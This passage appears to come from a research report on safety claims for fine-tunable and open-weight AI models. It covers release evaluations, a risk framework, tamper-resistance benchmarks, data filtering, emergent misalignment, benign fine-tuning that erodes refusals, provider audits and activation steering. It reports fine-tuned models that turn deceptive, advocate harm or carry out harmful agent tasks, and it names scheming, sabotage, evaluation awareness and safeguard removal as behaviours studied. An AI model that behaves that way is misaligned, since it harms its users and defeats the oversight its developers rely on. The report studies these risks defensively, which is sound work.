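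Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) describes internal evaluations, outside testing and a fine-tuning study. The internal evaluations measured Inkling's knowledge of weapons and cyberattacks, its ability to apply that knowledge, and its responses to a wide range of ordinary misuse and to harmful prompts paired with harmless look-alikes in 17 languages. Inkling's results were similar to those of other open-weight models.

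Four outside organizations tested the model before release. Scale AI looked for violations of the developer's rules on behavior, and Handshake AI examined conversations with vulnerable users on topics such as suicide and eating disorders. FAR.AI tried to draw out dangerous abilities related to weapons and cyberattacks. Apollo Research tested for loss-of-control behavior, in which an AI system escapes or undermines human oversight. Its tests covered sabotage, scheming (covertly pursuing unintended aims) and evaluation awareness (a model's ability to tell that it is being tested).

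The fine-tuning study was designed to elicit the model's worst-case capabilities. The model card likewise mentions copies with suppressed refusals, used to estimate what Inkling could do with weapons and cyberattacks without its safeguards. Both uses concern capability. For loss of control, the card describes tests of agentic capability, strategic deception and sabotage potential, but mentions no modified copies. It concludes that the model was "materially below frontier capabilities" in this area, which is again a finding of inability. That finding doesn't show whether Inkling is disinclined to sabotage, or whether it would stay that way after fine-tuning.

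In the card, Thinking Machines Lab also advises against using Inkling for medical, legal or safety-critical decisions without further fine-tuning, validation for the particular field and human oversight. Users who follow this advice will be using a fine-tuned variant, not the model that the company and its outside testers examined. The company does tell users to run their own evaluations, which would cover the variant if they did so.

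Thinking Machines Lab concluded that releasing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open models. Like OpenAI's comparison, this is a claim about marginal risk. In *Announcing Safety Research Grants*, the company lists the maximum risk a model can pose after release as an open research problem, and asks how safeguards degrade as an attacker uses more time, data or effort.

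### A framework for a distribution of variants

The gpt-oss and Inkling assessments were decisions about single releases. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) proposes general rules for such decisions. It comes from Concordia AI, a social enterprise concerned with AI safety, and Z.AI, the Chinese company that makes the GLM models. It adapts an earlier framework in which many procedures relied on developers being able to monitor use, restrict access or withdraw a model.

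Tse and colleagues ask developers to reason about "a distribution of possible downstream model variants" rather than a single deployed system. A distribution is more informative than the reachable set because it also includes how common each variant is likely to be, but it is harder to obtain. The framework has no method for estimating the proportions, and counts of downloads or repositories are incomplete evidence because nobody can see what people run on their own computers.

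What variants appear depends on who modifies the model. The framework distinguishes four tiers of actor:

| Tier | What people in it can do |
|---|---|
| Ordinary users | Run the model with existing software and published tricks, without changing its weights |
| Skilled developers | Fine-tune or edit the model on a single machine with public tools |
| Professional teams | Carry out full fine-tuning and build agents around the model |
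| Well-resourced actors | Apply money, computing power, expertise and private data comparable to those of a developer |

Inkling's size seems to keep most people out of the upper tiers, since even its compressed version needs at least 600 gigabytes of memory on specialized processors. But Tse and colleagues point out that ordinary users do not have to modify anything, because a professional team can remove the safeguards once and publish the result. The 10a Labs data fit this account. Most of those who compress and redistribute altered models did not alter them, and application builders pick whatever is easiest to install. A safety claim that relies on ordinary users' lack of skill therefore fails as soon as one skilled person shares a harmful variant.

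For this reason the framework judges a model by the most that a well-resourced actor could extract from its weights, and sets the danger threshold lower than for a closed model. It treats capability tests under adversarial fine-tuning as necessary before release. Strictly, such tests give a better lower bound on what attackers can achieve, for the reason given above, though Tse and colleagues describe them as giving an upper bound.

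The release decision depends on which of three zones the model falls into. A developer may publish the weights in full only if the model is in the green zone, where the remaining risk is broadly acceptable "for both the base model and potential post-release modifications", including maliciously fine-tuned variants. The developer should restrict or stage the release if the model is in the yellow zone, and suspend it if the model is in the red zone.

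Under the green-zone rule, an unmodified model that passes every test still does not qualify if people could turn it into something unacceptable. No useful model would satisfy a literal reading of this rule for the kinds of harm that any capable assistant could commit. The rule is workable because the phrase "broadly acceptable" leaves room to judge how likely and how severe the harm from modified versions would be.

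### Why the framework leaves out loss of control

Tse and colleagues cover misuse and accidents among the risks that openness changes, but they deliberately omit loss of control because they see no substantial evidence that open-weight release makes this risk worse than proprietary release does. They say they will add it if such evidence appears.

However, the framework's own list of accident risks includes evidence that fine-tuning on common, harmless datasets can unintentionally weaken a model's safety training, as several studies mentioned earlier found. Emergent misalignment also suggests that fine-tuning can have unintended effects on a model's behavior. If ordinary modification can change what a model tends to do, and anyone can modify open weights without limit, it is natural to expect more models with harmful tendencies in use.

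There are two arguments in defense of the omission. First, most of the evidence on benign fine-tuning concerns refusals, and a model that stops refusing harmful requests does not necessarily become inclined to evade human control. Second, the comparison is with proprietary release, which may include a fine-tuning service. A customer could use the same data to misalign a copy through that service, so the fact that this training can misalign a model does not by itself count against open release.

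The host of a closed model can monitor fine-tuned copies and withdraw a misaligned one, but a publisher of weights cannot, and anyone who fine-tunes an open model may pass the copy on to others who train it again. Open models could therefore do more damage before anyone stopped them, even if open and closed models became misaligned equally often under fine-tuning. This is an argument rather than a measurement, but someone could test it, for instance by fine-tuning an open model for a range of ordinary jobs and running sabotage tests on each copy.

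"No substantial evidence" also mostly reflects how few people have looked, and this will remain true until developers routinely give modified copies of their models to outside testers. OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab both prepared modified copies before release, but the tests they describe running on those copies measured capability. A developer could give the same copies to a group such as Apollo Research at modest extra cost.

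The omission leaves developers with an unclear instruction. The framework adopts red lines from its companion document, including one for loss of control. A developer must therefore suspend a release if the model crosses that line, and must consider variants when deciding whether a model is in the green zone. But developers get no guidance on how the propensities of variants affect the risk of loss of control. It is safest to treat that risk as unassessed rather than low.

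### Safeguards meant to survive tampering

Developers who cannot control what people do with a model's weights might still be able to make its good behavior hard to remove. Researchers have proposed dozens of methods for this, known as tamper-resistant safeguards, which would increase the effort needed to produce a harmful version of the model.

Let R(b) be the set of models that someone can reach by spending at most b on data, labor and computing. A larger budget can only add models to this set. Let b* be the smallest budget needed to reach a model m whose rate of misbehavior, p(m), exceeds the acceptable level ε. A developer could truthfully claim that p(m) ≤ ε for every m in R(b) if b < b*. For Llama 2-Chat 70B, the 2023 experiment described earlier implies that b* for compliance with harmful requests is below $200, counting only computing. A good safeguard might raise that figure to $1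 million.

Even that would not protect against everyone with less than $1 million, because once one person pays to create the harmful variant and publishes it, everyone else can download it. The claim is worth little unless b* exceeds the budget of every person or group that would be willing to share such a variant.

Current methods fall far short of this. *TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models against nine kinds of tampering. Sixteen were ordinary models, and five were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other researchers had specially defended. Eight of the attacks fine-tuned the model, two of them on harmless data, and the ninth disturbed its internal representations. For each pairing of model and attack, the study tried 40 configurations and kept the one that produced the most harmful answers, provided that the model's score on a general knowledge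 test fell by no more than a tenth.

The harmfulness scale ran from 0 to 1 and measured how fully and convincingly a model answered dangerous requests. All 21 models, including the defended ones, scored above 0.74 after the attack that was most effective against each. The limit on how much ability a model could lose makes this result more persuasive, because without it some attacks produced models that scored as harmful but had become too incompetent to help anyone.

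These figures describe the worst case a determined searcher could find. A company that fine-tunes once on harmless data, with ordinary settings, will usually do less damage than the worst of 40 attempts. The 21 models had at most eight billion parameters, although the study also tested models of 32 and 70 billion. The score measures willingness to help with dangerous requests, so it doesn't show how tampering affects unprompted misbehavior.

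Claims that a new safeguard works need particular care. Developers have often reported that their defenses resist thousands or tens of thousands of steps of adversarial training, but according to a review cited by Hossain and colleagues, the best defenses last only several hundred steps when other researchers attack them. Common evaluation methods can make safeguards look more durable than they are, according to Tse and colleagues, who cite *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, a 2024 paper by Qi, Wei and colleagues. Tse and colleagues also report that attackers have broken leading unlearning methods by fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples.

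Such mistakes can arise because a team tests its defense against the attacks it has thought of, and may have tuned the defense on those same attacks. TAR's failure under a single attack, described earlier, shows that a defense that has withstood many attacks may still fail against another. A developer who wants to rely on a safeguard should report which attacks it withstood and how much data and training those attacks used, and should have someone else try to break it.

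### Filtering the training data

A developer can also prevent a model from learning dangerous material by removing that material from the pretraining data, the large body of text the model first learns from. This is the most promising method so far. Tse and colleagues summarize recent studies in which models trained on filtered data resisted adversarial fine-tuning far better than models that developers had patched afterwards, with no loss of performance on unrelated tasks.

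Safety training leaves most of a model's knowledge in place and teaches the model not to use some of it, so a little further training can undo that training. If filtering kept the model from acquiring the knowledge, an attacker has to find the missing material and teach it to the model, which takes far more data and effort. In the notation above, filtering raises b* for a capability, where making an attack harder offers the most protection.

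OpenAI had less encouraging results with gpt-oss, for which it filtered out some hazardous text and cut the amount of data from several biology collections by about half. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been reduced in this way. After they removed refusals from both models, gpt-oss did no worse at biology than its general ability would predict. But texts on the same subject repeat one another, so half of a collection may teach a model nearly as much as all of it. The comparison shows that partial reduction achieved little, but it is much weaker evidence about thorough removal.

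Even if a developer thoroughly removes dangerous texts from the training data, the model can still follow a dangerous procedure that a user pastes into the prompt or that it finds through a search tool. Researchers also do not yet reliably know which texts produce which abilities, so the developer may remove the wrong ones.

Filtering poses a further problem for propensity claims, because it works on knowledge that is rare, specialized and separable from everything else the model has to know, and dispositions do not depend on such knowledge. A coding agent needs to understand software to sabotage it, but a developer cannot filter out that understanding because the agent also needs it to write code. To deceive a user, an agent needs some idea of what people believe and what would mislead them, which it will pick up from novels, news reports and ordinary conversation. A trustworthy agent differs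 from an untrustworthy one mostly in how it uses abilities that both have, and a modest amount of later training can change how an agent uses them.

Careful selection of training data may also influence a model's dispositions. Tse and colleagues mention research in which curated training texts made models less susceptible to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. That result concerns how models respond to prompts and does not establish that the improvement would survive fine-tuning. Kawin Ethayarajh, a University of Chicago researcher quoted in The Irish Times, doubts that leaving out harmful data makes a model well behaved. He suggests that it could make the model naive, and so unable to recognize when somebody is using it maliciously.

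Filtering therefore strengthens the inability argument for selected harms, such as help with biological weapons, for both the original model and its variants. It provides almost no evidence about whether a fine-tuned coding assistant will sabotage its user's work.

### Staged release

Developers can also use a staged release to delay the point at which others can make a wide range of modified versions. They expand access only when the evidence from one stage supports moving to the next. Thinking Machines Lab lists monitored access over the internet, hosted fine-tuning and access for vetted defenders as possible stages before publication of the weights.

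Each stage needs its own claim because R grows from one stage to the next. Hosted fine-tuning is the best stage for collecting evidence about the propensities of ordinary variants, because the developer can examine the fine-tuned copies and learn how real customers' data change the model's behavior. After the weights are published, the developer can no longer see the copies people make.

Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in this way in August 2026. Because the model could be used for both good and harm, the company said, it first had vetted security partners evaluate the model in controlled settings. It then widened access, and published the full weights only after completing its safety evaluations. Tse and colleagues, some of whom work at Z.AI, present the release as an example of good practice. The staged release meant the company could have withheld the weights if the early evaluations had gone badly,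 and it gave defenders some time to prepare.

The delay did not reduce the range of variants that people could eventually make from the weights. SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models* reports that a company now sells access to a version of GLM-5.3 without its safeguards. A developer can stop a staged release before its last stage, but it cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded. Any safety claim it makes when it publishes the weights therefore has to allow for every later variant, including those made with methods not yet invented.

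## What does customer fine-tuning do to a model that behaved well before?

A company that hosts its customers' fine-tuned models can test and withdraw them, but it has less control over how fine-tuning changes them. Researchers have made well-behaved models broadly harmful by fine-tuning them on a narrow set of bad examples, and have weakened models' safety training with examples that contained nothing harmful.

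### What the customer changes and what the provider controls

OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, a guide for customers, describes how a fine-tuning service works. The customer picks a base model and a training method, and writes and uploads at least ten examples, each pairing a prompt with the answer the model should give. OpenAI recommends starting with 50 good examples, so a customer can make a new variant with an afternoon's work.

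OpenAI decides which models customers can train, which methods they can use and whether a finished copy may go into service. The customer supplies the data, which largely determines how the copy will behave. Customers can also fine-tune a copy they fine-tuned earlier, so the sequences of changes that the definition of the reachable set covers are possible here too. OpenAI saves the model after each pass through the training data and keeps the last three versions available, so one training job can add three variants to the reachable set.

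### Emergent misalignment

In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) gave the best-known example of fine-tuning with unexpectedly broad effects. They fine-tuned several models to answer programming requests with code containing security flaws that the requests had not asked for. The models then misbehaved on questions unrelated to programming. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the fine-tuned GPT-4o told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money and argued for wiping out humanity. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight programming model.

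*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that the dataset contained 6,000 examples and summarizes the misalignment rates. Betley and colleagues had another language model rate each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. They counted an answer as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence, which excluded gibberish. By this measure, 20% of answers to eight selected questions were misaligned, compared with 6% of answers to 48 questions that the researchers had registered in advance. The lower rate is probably the better guide to how often such a copy misbehaves in general, because the researchers chose the eight questions themselves. Neither rate measures how often the copy would harm a particular customer's users.

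Two comparisons helped show what caused the effect. Models that Betley and colleagues trained on secure code did not become broadly misaligned, so programming data alone was not responsible. When the researchers kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that the user wanted flawed code for a computer security course, most of the broad misalignment disappeared. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) describes both controls as free of the effect.

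The code was nearly the same in the harmful and educational datasets, so the flaws alone cannot explain the result. A common explanation is that the examples also show what kind of author wrote them. Someone who gives flawed code to a user who wanted working code is careless or malicious, while a teacher who writes the same code for a security class is helpful. On this view, training on the harmful dataset makes the model more likely to write as a careless or malicious author would on any subject.

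A company could create something like the first dataset by accident if it trained a coding assistant on its own old software without noticing the security flaws in it. Most of the examples would probably be sound, but a minority of bad ones may be enough to misalign the model. Gulati and Raval (2026), in *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, trained Gemma3-4B, a small model that handles text and images, on pictures of faces paired with racist remarks. They then scored its answers to unrelated questions from 0 to 100, with higher scores for worse misalignment. On questions with images, the original model scored 1.4, a copy trained on data that was one-tenth harmful scored 39, and a copy trained only on harmful data scored 71.

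The figure for a tenth needs checking because the paper gives exactly the same score and margin of error, 39.12 ± 1.51, for a copy with a much smaller adapter and entirely harmful data. One of the two may be a copying mistake. The scores also overstate typical behavior, because the researchers kept the worst of three answers to each question. A more secure finding is that the test format mattered a great deal. The copy that scored 71 on image questions scored only 41 on text-only questions. The copy with the smallest adapter scored 39 on image questions but 1.2 on text-only questions, close to a healthy model's score, so a provider that tested it only with text would have concluded that nothing was wrong.

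### Was the tendency already there?

A defender of the original model can argue that fine-tuning created the bad behavior, so the modified copy's answers are not evidence about the original. Nadaf tested a version of this claim on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open-weight model with 14 billion parameters.

The study compares two explanations of why narrow training has broad effects. According to the first, a model has an internal representation of the kind of author whose text it is producing. Bad examples on one subject shift that representation, which changes the model's behavior on every subject because it uses the same representation for all of them. According to the second, which doesn't require such a representation, training adjusts the model in whatever ways help it reproduce the examples, and some of those adjustments happen to affect unrelated behavior.

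Nadaf looked for the author representation before doing any harmful training. The model read the same text twice, once after an instruction that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after an instruction that described the same speaker as careful. Because only the instruction changed, the difference in activations reflected what the model had been told about the speaker. Nadaf repeated this with several descriptions in each of four subject areas, including code. In each area, four directions captured the main differences. These directions form a subspace, a small part of the 5,120-dimensional space of the model's activations.

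The four subspaces overlapped by 0.513 on a scale from 0 to 1, about 657 times as much as random subspaces of the same size. This suggests the model represents a reckless doctor and a reckless programmer in partly the same way. Most of the shared subspace also lay outside the subspace Nadaf found for writing style, so a difference in tone does not explain the overlap.

The next experiment blocked the subspace while the model trained on bad advice. If the columns of a matrix V are perpendicular directions of length one that span the subspace, blocking replaces the activations h with

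h − VVᵀh.

Blocking removes the part of h that lies in the subspace and leaves the rest unchanged. Without blocking, 27.7% of the fine-tuned model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, compared with none of 2,100 answers when the subspace was blocked throughout training. Blocking a random subspace of the same size gave a rate of 27.5%.

Nadaf then took the original model, which had received no harmful training, and added the subspace to its activations while it ran, a form of activation steering. As the strength increased, the share of misaligned answers rose from 0% to 0.3%, 5.6%, 19.8% and 45.4%, and at least 98% of the answers remained coherent. A random direction of the same strength produced no misalignment.

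These results count against the claim that fine-tuning creates the behavior from nothing. The misaligned copy relied partly on something already in the original model, and without it the same training did not produce broad misalignment. But the original model was not disposed to misbehave in any ordinary sense, because it gave no misaligned answers until someone altered its activations. A model probably needs some way to represent a reckless speaker in order to write a convincing villain or recognize reckless advice. Finding that representation is therefore weak evidence that the model tends to act on it.

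The misaligned copy is good evidence that the original can easily become misaligned, but it reveals little about how the original behaves unmodified. In the pharmacy example, the evaluator gave the copy a 60% chance of misbehaving even if the original had no hidden disposition. The subspace result is a reason to keep that figure high for training data of this kind, so she should draw only a weak conclusion about the original from the copy's misbehavior.

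The study has several weaknesses, most of which Nadaf points out. Blocking the subspace also stopped the model from learning the narrow task, and its rate of bad advice on questions about the subject of its training fell from about 90% to zero. The intervention may have removed the capacity to represent any bad character, rather than a mechanism specific to broad misalignment. Nadaf studied only one model, which had already been through safety training, so nobody knows whether the subspace came from the original text data or the later training.

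Nadaf also failed to reproduce Betley and colleagues' finding that insecure code causes more misalignment than the educational version. Copies trained on the insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% for copies trained on the educational version. The expected difference appeared only in a finer measurement of how the first training step changed the probabilities of misaligned answers, where it was about 7% of the shift that both datasets produced. The evidence for the author explanation thus comes from a model whose answers did not show the effect of the author's apparent intent.

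The attempted remedies depended heavily on timing. When Nadaf blocked the subspace only after a copy had finished training, misalignment fell by about a third. Three attempts to edit the tendency out of the weights failed. After one of them, the subspace had almost entirely re-formed, and steering at the same strength as before brought the misbehavior back. Prevention can also backfire. Nadaf cites an experiment by Drake and Eberstadt (2026) in which steering a smaller model away from the bad persona during training raised misalignment from 24% to 51%. A provider that discovers a misaligned copy should probably discard it and retrain from the original with better data.

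### Which models change, and how

Most studies of emergent misalignment use a few models and a few questions, which makes their rates hard to compare. Domingues and colleagues built a benchmark, EMERGE, and applied the same procedure to eight open-weight models and 13 harmful datasets. The benchmark has 3,202 test items covering eight kinds of misbehavior, including deception, discrimination, sycophancy and help with dangerous acts. For each harmful dataset, they left out test items on the same subject, because a model trained to give bad financial advice has not generalized if it only gives more bad financial advice.

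Twelve of the 13 datasets had a control, a copy of the model trained on the same prompts but with good answers. The controls' scores barely moved, which suggests that the prompts, the subject and the act of training were not enough to cause misbehavior.

Some models misbehave more than others to begin with, so the benchmark measures how much of the remaining room for misbehavior the training used up. If r is the rate before training and r′ the rate afterwards, the shift is

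Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r).

For example, a model that goes from 20% to 60% has a shift of 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5. A shift of zero means no change. The table gives the average over all 13 datasets.

| Model | Average shift, all behaviors | Shift in deception | Change in ability (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | 0.641 | −6.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | 0.446 | −1.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | 0.408 | +1.0 |
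| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | 0.587 | +1.3 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | 0.583 | −5.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | 0.334 | +0.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | 0.425 | +0.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | 0.005 | +0.2 |

Size does not explain the differences, since the 70-billion-parameter model came second and a 4-billion-parameter model fifth. The two newest models changed least, which might mean that developers have become better at making good behavior last. Qwen3.8-27B may also have changed little because the adapters Domingues and colleagues used act on the attention mechanism, which moves information between words, in only 16 of its 64 layers. A different training method might have changed it more. The researchers also trained each model only once on each dataset, so repeating the training could give different results.

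Similar caution applies to Ministral's score. The model became less capable as well as more harmful, so some of its bad answers may be mistakes. However, Gemma-3-4B lost almost as much ability with a much smaller shift toward harmful answers, so lost ability probably doesn't fully explain Ministral's score.

The benchmark also shows that a single misalignment rate can miss changes in specific behaviors. On average across the eight models, training on insecure code produced a misalignment rate of 0.00 on Betley and colleagues' eight questions but a shift of 0.18 in discrimination. Among pairs of copies with identical rates on those questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behavior, most often deception. Gemma-4-31B looks nearly immune by its average, yet its shift in deception was 0.425. Before fine-tuning, the models were deceptive on 46% to 70% of the deception test items.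 A shift of 0.425 would take a model that started at 50% to about 71%.

This variation helps reconcile EMERGE with *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, which found consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models. Whether a model appears to be affected depends on the data, the training method and the questions. Even if most models in a study were safe, a provider's own model may not be, and a good result on one short list of questions is not enough to show that a customer's copy has kept its original propensities.

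### Harm from ordinary data

EMERGE's control data gave good answers to the same prompts as the harmful data, and fine-tuning on it left the models almost unchanged. Other kinds of benign data have done more damage, mainly by making models less willing to refuse harmful requests. Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Faithful Library for Auditing and Repairing Safety Drift*, trace this finding to a 2023 paper by Qi and colleagues, who fine-tuned an advanced model on a standard collection of instructions and answers with no harmful examples. The model then complied with harmful requests more often. Other researchers have since seen the same effect in several families of open-weight models.

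Why this happens is still disputed. One theory is that refusal depends on a few directions in the weights, and general training overwrites them because the new data contains nothing that should be refused. Seth and colleagues note that other researchers have found no clean separation between the changes that affect safety and those that affect ability.

*Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning* (Hahm, Min and colleagues, 2025) examines the effects of training models to act as agents, a practice that has become more common since 2023. The researchers trained models on ordinary demonstrations of browsing the web or writing and running code. They then gave the models harmful tasks and recorded how often each model carried them out or refused. The table shows the results for code, before and after fine-tuning.

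| Model | Harmful tasks carried out | Harmful tasks refused |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 43% → 66% | 15% → 3% |
| GLM-4-9B-Chat | 63% → 72% | 14% → 1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 58% → 86% | 6% → 3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 30% → 42% | 40% → 37% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 50% → 78% | 20% → 3% |

GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash showed the effect even though OpenAI and Google keep their weights private. Hahm and colleagues tested web browsing only with the three open models. After fine-tuning, the share of harmful web browsing tasks carried out rose from 24% to 62% for Llama, from 27% to 54% for GLM and from 14% to 57% for Qwen.

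Part of what Hahm and colleagues describe as misalignment is an increase in capability. An agent that gets better at completing tasks will complete more harmful tasks even if its willingness stays the same. After web training, Qwen refused 13% of the harmful tasks, up from 3%, but still carried out four times as many as before. GPT-4o mini's refusals of harmful coding tasks fell by only three percentage points, while its success on harmless tasks rose from 41% to 70%. Gemini's refusals, however, almost vanished, which is a real change in willingness. A developer needs to know which change occurred in order to fix it. Both changes matter for a safety claim about the copies in use, because either one leads the copies to do more harm when someone asks for it.

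The tendency to refuse may survive fine-tuning in a form that ordinary prompts no longer trigger. Before fine-tuning, Llama began every refusal in the web tests with "I cannot". Afterwards, it usually began by performing the task. When the researchers made the fine-tuned model start its response with "I can't", it refused every harmful web task. It also refused many harmless ones, and its success on ordinary web tasks fell from 22% to 10%. The researchers then used an automated search to find better opening phrases, which raised refusals of harmful requests by an average of 68% for web agents and 45% for coding agents, and reduced performance on ordinary tasks by only about 2%. A company that hosts a customer's agent could add such a phrase without retraining it.

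These experiments show what researchers can cause, but a provider also needs to know what happens when customers choose the data. *Safety Direction Adapter* offers some evidence from published models. Its main audit covered 14 small models from the Llama and Qwen families. Two were original models and 12 were relatives, most of them versions that other people had fine-tuned. On tests of compliance with harmful requests, scored from 0 to 100, the Llama relatives averaged 4.9 points lower than their original, and the Qwen relatives averaged 0.7 points higher than theirs.

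Results varied widely around the averages, and the paper concludes that the decline is "not a uniform safety collapse". One Llama version trained on safety-related data scored 14 points lower than the original, while another fine-tuned Llama scored 6 points higher. A Qwen version trained to call software functions scored 18 points higher but was 30 points worse at accepting harmless requests, which means much of its apparent safety came from refusing too often.

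Even the Llama average is questionable, because it includes the model as it was before Meta trained it to follow instructions, which is an ancestor of the original and not a modified copy. Without that model, the average decline is 3.1 points. The researchers also picked the models by hand and included deliberately unsafe ones. The audit covers so few models, all with fewer than two billion parameters, that a provider cannot use it to estimate how much safety its customers' copies will lose on average. It does show that copies of one model can differ widely in safety, so a provider can infer little about the next copy from testing a few others.

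### How providers check customers' models

*Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) explains that a provider can screen the training data, test the finished model and monitor the model in use. According to OpenAI's guide, the company tests each fine-tuned model in 13 categories, which include harassment, hate, instructions for illegal acts, self-harm, sexual content and violence. If the number of failed answers exceeds a category's threshold, OpenAI blocks the model and tells the customer which categories were responsible, so that the customer can change the data and try again.

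A considerable advantage of hosting is that the host can measure p(m) for each model m after a customer creates it, and refuse to run it if the result exceeds ε. The host then doesn't have to argue in advance that p(m) ≤ ε for every model in the reachable set. The safety claim covers the models actually in service, including those whose training data nobody foresaw.

It covers them only for the behaviors that the host tests. OpenAI's categories mostly concern a model's answers to prompts. None covers sabotaging a task, deceiving the user or writing insecure code, and the guide does not mention testing the copy as an agent. The category for advice that breaks OpenAI's policies might catch the pharmacy's harmful medical answers if the test included medical questions. OpenAI tells customers to run their own evaluations to check that a copy suits their purpose. The pharmacy knows what its customers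 ask and could write such a test in a day, although a small company may not realize that training on service transcripts can affect medical advice.

No combination of checks catches every harmful fine-tuning job. The auditing agent described earlier caught harmful jobs in 56.2% of audits when Egler and colleagues set it to raise false alarms on 1% of harmless ones. Some of the false alarms may have identified real problems in the model. Egler and colleagues attribute part of the error to weaknesses that the agent found in copies trained on innocent data. Flagging such a copy is a mistake if the goal is to identify malicious customers, but it may be a useful warning to someone deciding whether the copy is safe to run.

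### The closure of OpenAI's service

OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service in stages. On May 7, 2026, it stopped accepting organizations that had never fine-tuned a model. Since July 2, it has also turned away organizations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. OpenAI says the remaining customers will no longer be able to start new training jobs as of January 6, 2027.

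Existing copies will keep running after that date until OpenAI retires the models they came from. For many customers this will be soon, because OpenAI plans to shut down GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, along with their fine-tuned versions, on January 14, 2027. A customer who fine-tunes GPT-4.1 on the last permitted day will have about a week to use the copy. OpenAI recommends that customers of all four models move to the newer GPT-6 Luna. Those who do will be using a different model without their own training, so their tests of the old copy will not show how the replacement behaves.

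OpenAI gives no reason for the closure in its published timeline, and it has not attributed the decision to safety in anything it has published about the timetable. Tessl, which sells tools for reviewing code written by AI agents, connects the closure with newer models that make fine-tuning less necessary.

Whatever the reason, the closure shows that a host can shrink the set of reachable models after release. Once the service ends, customers can't use it to create new variants, and existing variants become unavailable when the host shuts down their base models.

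Customers can still fine-tune models through companies other than OpenAI. In early 2026, Microsoft extended fine-tuning of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on Foundry, its platform for building AI applications, for customers who started by the end of March. It plans to retire fine-tuned GPT-4o models on March 31, 2027, so copies on Microsoft's servers could outlast those on OpenAI's by more than two months. A claim about all variants of GPT-4o therefore has to cover both companies' services and whatever data filters and tests each applies. Egler and colleagues also list Google and Anthropic among the companies that have offered fine-tuning of closed models, and Thinking Machines Lab sells it for open ones.

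## What changes when users can steer a model's internal activations?

A host can test a fine-tuned copy before deploying it. Steering leaves less time for testing, because a user with a steering control can change the model between messages. A developer that offers such a control has to find out in advance which settings are safe.

### A continuous range of models

Activation steering changes a layer's activations from h to h + αv, where v is the direction and α the strength, and later layers use the altered values. To find a direction, researchers often run a model on pairs of prompts that differ in one respect, such as whether they include an instruction to answer in JSON, a common format for structured data. The average difference in activations gives v. Adding v makes JSON answers more likely even when the prompt doesn't include that instruction.

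Every value of α gives a slightly different model, m(α). If a service accepts any strength from 0 to 2, the reachable set is

R = { m(α) : 0 ≤ α ≤ 2 },

which has infinitely many members, and a claim about the release has to hold for all of them. A limit on α means something only if the developer also fixes v, since doubling v and halving α produces the same model.

Users can also combine directions in any proportions. With k controls, the activations become h + α₁v₁ + … + αₖvₖ, so someone could ask for a much warmer tone, slightly shorter answers and a little more technical detail.

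### Products that have offered steering

The best-documented product comes from Goodfire, a company that studies how AI models work internally. In September 2024, *Understanding and steering Llama 3* (McGrath, 2024) announced a public interface for steering Llama-3-8B. That December, Goodfire (2024) opened general access to a steerable version of Llama 3.3 70B through Ember, its hosted programming interface. Customers adjusted "features", such as one for conciseness. Features are recognizable patterns in the activations that a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, had identified. Goodfire's *Quickstart* showed customers how to edit features to create "model variants", then save and reload them. Goodfire also built a mode that used a short written request to choose which features to adjust and by how much. The company named Rakuten and Apollo Research among the early users.

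In Ember, Goodfire removed the features it associated with dangerous or explicit content and malicious behavior, and filtered users' inputs and the model's outputs. Safety researchers could apply for access to the removed features.

Goodfire has deprecated the demonstration interface and the API, according to a February 2026 notice at the top of its *Feature Steering for Reliable and Expressive AI Engineering*. The company now sells Silico, which The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico* describes as a platform for machine-learning research, at $1,000 a month per seat for enterprise customers. The directions are still available without Ember because Goodfire had already published the autoencoders, as its *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B* records. Neuronpedia, a public research platform, has enabled steering with the autoencoders for Llama 3.3 70B.

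Anthropic invited developers to apply for a trial service that let them adjust some internal features of its Claude models. On the sign-up form, Anthropic limited the service to experiments, not production use, and warned that it might discontinue the service at any time.

Steering by users of a hosted model is mainly a future possibility. But anyone can already steer an open-weight model on their own computer, and a developer can steer its own model without telling customers.

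### Steering that the developer applies to everyone

When a developer adds the same direction to a model's activations at the same strength for all users, the users can't adjust the steering. The safety claim has to be about the steered model, because that is the only one in service. Tests that the developer ran before adding the steering are evidence about the unsteered model.

*Steering Externalities* (Xiong, He and colleagues, 2026) measured how much difference this can make in three small open-weight models, Llama-2-7B-Chat, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B-it. The researchers used harmless data to build two useful steering directions. One made the models more compliant, so that they would refuse fewer harmless requests, and the other made them answer in JSON. The researchers then gave the steered models 400 harmful requests. The people making the requests could not see or change the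 steering.

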